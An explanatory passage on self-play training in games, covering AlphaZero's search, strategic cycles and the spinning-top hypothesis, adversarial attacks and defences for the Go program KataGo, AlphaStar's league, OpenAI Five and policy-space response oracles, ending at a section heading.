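Chess and Go have no dice, and Tesauro expected self-play in such games to need another source of randomness, perhaps by having the network choose its moves with some probability. DeepMind's programs add noise to the network's move probabilities during training so that it explores more moves (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

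The larger change was to put a deep search inside the training loop. AlphaGo Zero (2017) did this for Go, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. In both programs a single network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability p(a) for each legal move a, and a value v, which estimates the result of the game. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating three steps many times:

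1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards. At each position, take the move with the highest Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) is the average value of the continuations already explored after move a. U(a) is a bonus proportional to p(a)/(1 + N(a)), where N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move.
2. On reaching a position that is new to the tree, run the network on it to get its value and move probabilities.
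3. Use that value to update the averages of all the moves that led there.

The bonus first steers the search towards moves the network likes, then fades as the search tries them. The final search probabilities, π(a), depend on how often the search chose each move. The program plays a move according to these probabilities and does the same for the other side. After the game, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

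(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term pulls the value towards the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 70% and another 10%, but the first move loses a piece four moves later. Early simulations mostly follow the first move. Once they reach the loss, the first move's average value falls and the search turns to the second. If the second move ends up with 1,200 of 1,600 simulations, its search probability can be 75%, and training moves the network's probability for it from 10% towards 75%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better guess and can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

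AlphaGo Zero is much stronger with search than with its network alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives the finished program an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated most probable. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

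Search also makes cycling less likely than in the basic self-play loop, where the agent shifts towards whatever beat its latest copy. AlphaZero's network shifts towards moves that still look good after the search has tried many replies, including some that the current network would rarely choose. With enough simulations, the search would approach the best move against perfect play, whoever the opponent was, but 1,600 simulations still leave it far from that. The same network also evaluates the positions for both sides, so if it evaluates some type of position wrongly, the search can repeat the error unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences.

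### Results, and what more computing power adds

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested.

During training, AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best player so far, and a new version had to win 55% of its games against that player to replace it. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played its latest network, which is the form of self-play that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against an AlphaGo Zero with the same number of training steps.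 In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 155 and lost 6. In shogi it won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo. Independent training runs reached similar strength.

Later studies of smaller games found that strength grows predictably with computing power. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained AlphaZero on Hex and could calculate the computing power needed from the board size and the desired level of play. Performance rose smoothly, and extra computation during play could make up for less training. Jones noted that the results looked as if each agent had a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power and the agent with the better strategy won. If so, an agent with twice its opponent's computing power would win two games out of three.

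In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. They gave each agent a strength γ, defined so that agent i beats agent j with probability γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). With ample training, γ grew in proportion to the network's size raised to a fixed power a, so every doubling of the network adds about 120 × a Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar laws for Oware and checkers, though not all of them hold over the full range.

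These curves are good evidence that self-play in such games keeps paying off. But like Elo ratings, they cannot reveal cycles or exploitability.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general reason why self-play climbs in the games people like to play. It suggests that a game's strategies form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play.

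One argument starts from what keeps people interested in a game. They want to improve with practice, so the game must reward skill. They also want a choice of styles, and among middling players different styles tend to counter one another. Among the best players, there are fewer ways to play well, and skill decides most games. If this is right, self-play is most likely to cycle among middling strategies, and an agent that gets past them should improve more easily.

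Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle can be very wide. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. For any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^n strategies (rounded down to a whole number), such a game contains pure strategies whose results against each other match the table.

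The proof gives each strategy a number. Each strategy encodes its number in its moves and decodes its opponent's number from the replies. Both sides then play to produce the result the table lists for that pair. If the table makes each strategy beat all the earlier ones, except that the last loses to the first, the strategies form a cycle of length 2^n.

In Go, each player can spend the opening filling their own half of the board. They can fill its 180 points in 180! different orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits, and then the designated loser resigns. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits because the first move decides the game, yet it has a cycle of three strategies, so the theorem gives only a lower limit on cycle length.

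No sensible player would use the strategies in this proof. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top because they are designed neither to win nor to lose. The theorem shows that no training method could realistically find every cycle in Go, but an agent rewarded for winning may never encounter these particular ones.

### Layers, clusters and populations

If cycles are common in the middle, training against a population can help an agent get past them. Czarnecki and colleagues start with a simplified case, the layered game, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Cycles can therefore exist only within a layer, and the layers get narrower from the middle towards both ends.

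The smallest useful example is rock, paper and scissors plus a fourth strategy that beats all three. Suppose a learner accepts any strategy that beats its current opponents. If its only opponent is the latest strategy, it may cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever trying the fourth. If it must beat both rock and paper, it has to find the fourth, because none of the original three beats both. In general, self-play reaches stronger strategies if each new strategy beats every member of the population and the population is at least as large as the widest layer it must cross.

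Real games don't divide so neatly, because a generally weak strategy may beat one particular strong one. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore sort strategies by a method they call Nash clustering. They compute a Nash equilibrium over all the strategies, choosing the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly if there are several, and put every pure strategy it uses into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies and repeat the process to form each further cluster until no strategies are left. Large clusters indicate many cycles.

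In the earlier example with agents A, B and C and a cyclic term k, each agent forms its own cluster when k is below 2, and A's cluster comes first. When k is 3, the equilibrium uses all three agents, so they form a single cluster.

If a population contains an entire cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. A strategy from the same cluster or a lower one was available when the cluster's equilibrium was computed, so it cannot win on average against that equilibrium, which is a mixture of the cluster's members. It therefore cannot beat every member, because a strategy that did would win on average against any mixture of them.

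The guarantee covers one step at a time. The newcomer is in a higher cluster, but the population may contain only part of that cluster, in which case the guarantee does not apply to the next step.

### Testing the idea

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this shape in nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Go on boards of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 points, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they collected about 1,000 agents by using search programs with different depths and random seeds, and added some that tried to lose. They then played all the agents against each other. In every game, the clusters were largest at medium strength.

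Next they simulated training on these tables of results. They began with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Picking the weakest prevented lucky jumps to the top from making the method look better than it was. Small populations cycled. Larger ones climbed further before getting stuck, and above a critical size nearly all runs in the real games reached the strongest agents. No population size stopped the cycling in the disc game, but a population of one was enough to avoid it in a game built from Elo ratings alone.

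Colonel Blotto, in which players divide coins among several areas, did not fit the pattern either. Its clusters kept growing as play got stronger, because a good player must be equally ready to favour any of the areas. Self-play can therefore be hardest among the strongest players in games where optimal play depends on mixing many strategies.

The choice of agents may have produced some of the spinning-top shape. Many of the agents searched to a fixed depth and moved at random if the search did not settle the game, so shallow searchers with different random seeds played differently. In noughts and crosses, a search nine moves deep covers the whole game, which eliminates the random moves and automatically makes the top narrow. For StarCraft II, the researchers used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. They acknowledge that the early agents look hopeless partly because the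 later ones were trained specifically to beat them.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also provides some evidence that does not rely on sampling. It analyzes a small artificial game with all 161 pure strategies included, and the spinning-top shape still appeared. But the game was designed to have that shape, so the result does little to show that full-size chess or Go is similar.

Developers cannot calculate in advance how large a population they need, because finding the width of the widest layer means searching the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search and imitation of human play let an agent start higher up, where fewer opponents are enough. That would explain why AlphaZero succeeded with only its latest network. However, they used the training method that worked for each program to infer how much of the top it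 had to cross, so AlphaZero's success can't also be evidence for the explanation.

### Cycles in human chess and Xiangqi

Human games offer a check that doesn't depend on search programs. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion games from the online servers Lichess and FICS, sampling 120,000 games a month from Lichess. They grouped players into rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between bands. Clusters of strategies were largest, and cycles of three most common, at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. In simulated training on these results, populations of 50 or more strategies reached the top of the ratings.

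The measurements fit the hypothesis, but part of the pattern could be an artifact of the data. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions never form cycles. Most of the players are rated between 1300 and 1700, so more of the results outside that range are probably filled in. Chance can also create false cycles. If three players are equally good and each pair plays one decisive game, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Treating a band as one strategy also hides the differences in style between its members, which the hypothesis is about.

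*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Cycles were again most common at middling ratings, among bands with average win rates between 40% and 60%. This data set is much smaller, and even with only 50 rating bands, there would be about eight games for each of the 1,225 pairings.

Li and colleagues also looked for cycles among agents from a single self-play run. They trained an AlphaZero program on Xiangqi and found three checkpoints that beat one another in a circle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, equal players could easily produce a 54% result by chance, so one of the three links is doubtful. If the cycle is real, it is far weaker than the one in rock-paper-scissors, where each move always beats the next.

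They then built JiangJun, which uses AlphaZero's search but trains against opponents drawn from a Nash equilibrium over a population of players. It beat their standard AlphaZero program in more than 85% of games. To estimate exploitability, they trained a new opponent against each program. These opponents won 25.5% of their games against standard AlphaZero and 8.4% against JiangJun.

The comparison favours the population method, but these figures cannot measure either program's full exploitability. A best response would score at least 50%, because a copy of the program would. Either the percentages leave out draws or the trained opponents were far from the best possible. In Go, researchers who trained opponents to beat a superhuman program had much more success.

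## KataGo: superhuman and still beatable

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the leading open-source Go program. It learns by self-play, like AlphaZero. Developers measure the size of its search in visits, where one visit is one pass down the tree of possible continuations. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo's 2022 network was already much stronger than the best human players. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against this network at that setting.

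The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a strategic cycle. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the amateur always beats the attacker and always loses to KataGo, then the unexploitable mix of the three uses each about a third of the time, almost as in rock-paper-scissors. The spinning-top hypothesis predicts that cycles become rare near the top of a game, but this one includes a superhuman player and two weak ones.

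On the same scale, the attacker averages about 0.95 per game, so KataGo at 4,096 visits is nearly as exploitable as a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock.

### Training an opponent to beat one player

Wang and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack therefore required the ability to run KataGo on any position, but not access to its weights.

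The researchers first trained the attacker against an early KataGo checkpoint that played without search, because a beginner that loses every game to a superhuman program has little to learn from. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later checkpoint. After the last checkpoint, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attack exploited how a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker used 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

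A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped the trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched version, which produced the attack with the 97.3% win rate. That attack works with or without the patch. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), which they estimate is about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

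### The circular trap

In Go, the players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how the attack unfolds:

1. The attacker forms a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own.
2. The attacker builds a second ring outside KataGo's, which leaves KataGo's stones trapped between the two.
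3. The attacker fills the last empty points next to KataGo's ring and removes the whole ring from the board.

KataGo's stones surround a small enemy group while the opponent surrounds them from outside. KataGo could easily save its stones by capturing the small group first, and even amateurs almost always see this. KataGo has many opportunities to do it but plays elsewhere. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before its stones are captured.

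People can learn to use the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

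Other players have used the trap against other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, less often than it beat KataGo. But the attacker had learned to predict only KataGo's replies, and amateurs can beat the attacker, so even these few wins suggest that the programs share KataGo's flaw.

### Three defences

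In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), many of the same researchers tested three ways to remove the weakness. They attacked each defended program with the method they had used on the original.

**Hand-made positions.** Wu had already begun this defence himself in December 2022, when he set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which the circular trap was under way. He later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped working, winning none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

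Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. A new circular attack won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but another circular attack won 75% of games against the May network.

The December 2023 network also had a different kind of weakness. Go forbids moves that would recreate an earlier board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones where it could normally capture one back, but this rule forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although 64 were enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

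The second defence started with the 2022 network and its original attacker and ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender until it won most games at a chosen search budget or reached a compute limit. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

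KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore used self-play to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, without retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

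The table gives the main results. Each attacker used 600 visits per move, and its compute figure includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original circular | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022 network) | Original circular | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
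| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New circular | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New circular | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Newer circular | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Newer circular | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
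| Nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh circular | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained circular | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The first two rows give 10% and not 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.)

The transformer result is weaker evidence than the others that attacks need little compute. That program was trained for only 563 GPU-days, and the attacker used several times as much in total, including about 400 GPU-days to adapt the old attack. But the experiment shows that replacing the convolutional network is not enough to remove the flaw.

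The attacker's 42% win rate in the table matters because it had much less training than the defender and won because the defender made a blunder that amateurs avoid. The result doesn't raise the lower bound on exploitability, since a copy of the defender would win more often.

### Beating every past opponent is not enough

The nine-round contest is the most informative of the three experiments for self-play, because Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender. The results showed no sign of either side cycling through strategies. With at least 16 visits per move, the defenders typically beat the attacker they had just trained against and all the earlier ones. The attackers also beat the earlier defenders. Three attackers did relatively poorly against the defender they were trained to beat, but the final attacker beat every defender.

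Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the final defender. They started it from a checkpoint of the original attacker from before it discovered the circular trap, and gave it no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. The new attacker found a version of the trap with a stretched ring and won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the defender's total.

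A program can beat every past opponent and still be easy for a new one to exploit. The defender's training data included games from all the earlier rounds, which helps explain why it could still beat old attackers. But each of those attackers was a further-trained version of the one before, and all of them used circular traps. Keeping old opponents in the training data prevents forgetting, but it doesn't add kinds of opponent that never appeared in earlier rounds.

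The nine rounds did make the defender harder to beat when it searched more. The fresh attacker's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, and more training did not raise it. A second new attacker, which started from the finished original attack, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed at high search budgets. The 5% figure slightly overstates the attacker's efficiency, because more than three quarters of the defender's compute went into KataGo's ordinary training before the contest began. The fresh attack used about a fifth as much compute as the roughly 6,600 GPU-days the contest added.

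The defence's nine rounds of training also made the program weaker by the usual test of playing strength. With both networks at 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender.

Since every imperfect Go program loses to some opponent, Tseng and colleagues suggest three more useful tests of robustness:

- whether the program makes losing blunders that a reasonably skilled human would avoid
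- how much compute it takes to train an attacker that beats it
- how quickly extra search removes the weakness

Every program tested failed the human comparison. The other two tests show more of what a defence has gained, but they require researchers to train new attackers, because results against old attackers are not enough.

### Why does KataGo miss it?

One explanation is that circular groups are very rare in self-play. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that they probably do appear in the training data, but very rarely. Self-play may help keep them rare because the same network plays both sides. If it evaluates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to try to surround it. Tseng and colleagues likewise suggest that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Pollack and Blair's "mediocre stable states"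 in backgammon involve the same problem, with two matched learners failing to exploit each other's weaknesses.

Hand-made positions worked against the original attacker, which supports this explanation. But rarity can't be the full explanation, because the defender in the nine-round contest played 18% of its games against attackers that used circular traps and still lost to a new variant. The network also seems to generalise badly from one circular position to another.

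Wu's account of the mistake helps explain why. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can never fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule of thumb can fail when a group loops back on itself, because stones that look disconnected up close are connected around the loop. Wu thinks the network relies on patterns like this, which work for ordinary groups but give wrong answers for loops. People can usually grasp the exception after a few examples.

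The gift attack fits the same pattern. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, Wu noted that the shape comes up fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless. The choice of repetition rule almost never affects the right move, so training has done little to teach the network when it does.

More self-play did not steadily remove such weaknesses either, at least in this case. The attack that beat KataGo's latest network playing without search also worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but it did not work well against an even earlier, weaker checkpoint.

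### Would more search or more training be enough?

More search made the undefended network harder to beat, lowering the attacker's win rate from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by 10 points or more either way. Even at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won most of its games.

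The search still repeats the network's misjudgement of the ring unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The gift attack takes only two or three moves, so search corrects the mistake more easily. Tseng and colleagues also found that extra search helped defenders less against the strongest attackers than against copies of themselves with a fixed search budget.

The case for more training is stronger. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it, so training against enough attacks might leave nothing to exploit. Wang and colleagues also thought that much more training of this kind could make attacks on KataGo require too much compute to be practical, since retraining the attacker against the May 2023 network took more compute for each gain in win rate than the original attack had.

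The later results don't yet show the defence closing in on KataGo's last weaknesses. As Wu added more positions, the best new circular attacks won 47%, 65% and then 75% of games at 4,096 visits against networks from May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024. These numbers aren't a clean trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the later KataGo networks used a new design. But if the defence were closing in, successful attacks should have become harder to find. Wu doubts that adding examples can remove the weaknesses completely, because the size of the ring, the space around each group and the number of groups involved can combine in too many ways.

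A frozen program is also an unusually easy target because an attacker can play it thousands of times without it adapting, whereas a human opponent would become suspicious after losing to the same trick twice. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, programs that keep learning while attackers probe them, and training methods that use populations or are designed to find a Nash equilibrium directly.

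### What has changed since

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to misjudge, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to them.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may reduce the flaw. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two types of layer. They tested the network from 24 positions that already contained circular groups, playing 30 games from each against the original attacker. The attack succeeded in 24% of games, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and defences failed that test in the earlier experiments.

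Ju and colleagues trained both of these networks on a million human games rather than through self-play. The convolutional network still fell into the trap most of the time, so self-play cannot be the only possible cause. Human games presumably also contain few circular groups, so the weakness is more likely to come from rare examples and poor generalisation than from self-play alone.

KataGo gained transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These are gains in ordinary strength, and it remains open how well the new networks resist an attacker trained specifically against them.

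In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to the Korean newspaper report *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). The conditions favoured Shin. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, and then protected his lead. Shin needed a two-stone start to win the match with ordinary play, whereas Pelrine had used the circular trap to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

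## StarCraft II and Dota 2: training against a population

KataGo's self-play rarely produced the kind of opponent that could beat it. One remedy is to train an agent against a population that includes opponents built to exploit it. DeepMind did this in 2019 for StarCraft II, a video game in which many strategies counter one another.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Both act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they often have to choose an army before they know what it will face. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, picks its actions with a neural network alone, without the look-ahead search that makes AlphaZero less likely to cycle.

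### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" of twelve agents that trained in parallel for 44 days. The system regularly saved checkpoints of them as opponents and had almost 900 by the end. The agents had three kinds of job:

- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to play well against everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents, 50% against checkpoints from the whole league, and 15% against past main exploiters and older main agents they could no longer beat.
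- Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against all the checkpoints, to find strategies that no one in the league could beat.

Like the attacker that beat KataGo, an exploiter could succeed with a trick that would fail against anyone else. Once a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or reached a limit of four billion steps, the system saved a checkpoint of it and reset it to its starting weights. The main agents then trained against the checkpoint, while the reset exploiter trained to find another trick. League exploiters followed similar rules, but the system had only a 25% chance of resetting them after saving a checkpoint.

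Vinyals and colleagues chose the learner's opponents from the checkpoints by how often the learner beat them. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favours hard opponents more strongly. The chance of playing each opponent is its share of the total weight.

Suppose a main agent beats 99 checkpoints in 90% of games but always loses to the hundredth. If it played them all equally often, only 1% of its games would be against the one that always beats it, and those losses would have little effect on its training. With p = 2, about half of its games would be against that opponent.

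An agent also learns little if it loses nearly every game. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore weighted opponents by x(1 − x), which is largest for an evenly matched opponent.

### The role of human data

Every agent in the league first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Learning from scratch is hard in StarCraft II because a new strategy usually makes results worse at first. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often when it starts building aircraft, until it learns to use them.

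Human data also guided the later training. It penalized agents for moving away from the action probabilities learned by imitation, and it sometimes gave main agents extra reward for following a build order from a human game.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss players and less training. Without human data, the agent reached an Elo rating of 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" computer player at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning from that starting point raised the rating only to 1,020, but adding the penalty raised it to 1,400 and adding build orders raised it to 1,540. None of their changes to how opponents were chosen made nearly as much difference as human data.

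### What each part of the league added

In the same simplified setting, a main agent was trained without any exploiters. The last column gives its lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over the run.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
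| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone was almost as strong as the best mixture, but on average it lost to at least one of its own past versions. Playing all past versions equally often prevented this, but the agent improved much more slowly because it spent many games on opponents it already beat. The mixture improved as quickly as self-play without forgetting how to beat past versions, but this advantage was barely visible in Elo ratings.

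Adding main exploiters to this mixture raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, letting each side choose its best mixture of agents. On this measure of exploitability, a league of main agents alone scored 6%, a league with main exploiters scored 35%, and a league with both kinds of exploiter scored 62%.

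These comparisons probably make the full league look somewhat better than it is. The opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full league's training, so an agent that had trained with league exploiters was better prepared for them. The comparison of whole leagues also counts the exploiters as players, so part of the gain comes from having more varied agents to choose from.

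### Did the full league avoid cycling?

In the 44-day run, newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues searched the cross-play matrix for cycles of three agents in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million cycles that included an exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because many more of the possible groups include an exploiter. But an equilibrium computed over all the league's players also put most of its weight on recent players, which would not happen if the main agents were only cycling through strategies.

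The researchers also trained 17 opponents outside the league to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with defensive cannons. The main agents could beat a steadily growing share of these opponents. The main exploiters' ratings fell over the run, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit.

A main exploiter resembles the fresh attackers trained against KataGo, but it trained for much less time. At the learning speed that Vinyals and colleagues report, four billion steps take about one day, or 2% of a main agent's training, compared with about 5% for the fresh attack on KataGo's final defender. The exploiters also started from imitations of human play and were penalized for departing from it, so they were unlikely to discover a strategy very different from anything people do.

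The finished agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races on the game's public server, which placed them above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played on anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them. Vinyals and colleagues note that the matches do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI used a simpler mixture of opponents for Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled each hero with a copy of the same network. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Hernandez and colleagues explain that its chance of meeting a particular past version depended on an estimate of how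 much it could still learn from that version.

OpenAI Five's developers varied its training games by randomising parts of them, including the heroes and the items they bought, instead of training opponents specifically to exploit it. They also restricted the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had started. It won 99.0% of the remaining games.

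Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five in a total of 42 games, so 13 of those wins went to teams that had already beaten it once. The repeat wins could mean that some teams had found a reliable trick, or that teams good enough to win once by ordinary play were more likely to win again, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

The average team also played fewer than three games, which gave it far less time to search for a weakness than KataGo's attackers had.

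### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's developers set the proportions of the league by hand. A more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates which opponents to train against. A policy is an agent's strategy, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a best response.

The method extends double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003 for games small enough to compute best responses exactly. Marc Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact best responses with reinforcement learning in 2017. Each round has four steps:

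1. Play every pair of agents in the population against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each player's only choice is which agent to use, and solve it for a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against the equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and repeat, until no new agent can beat the mixture.

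In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock develops as follows:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability | Agent added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | None |

PSRO's first two updates are the same as in ordinary self-play. In the third round, self-play would respond to scissors alone and return to rock. PSRO still has rock and paper in its table, so it finds the balanced mixture and stops. Fictitious play approaches that mixture gradually.

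### What PSRO guarantees

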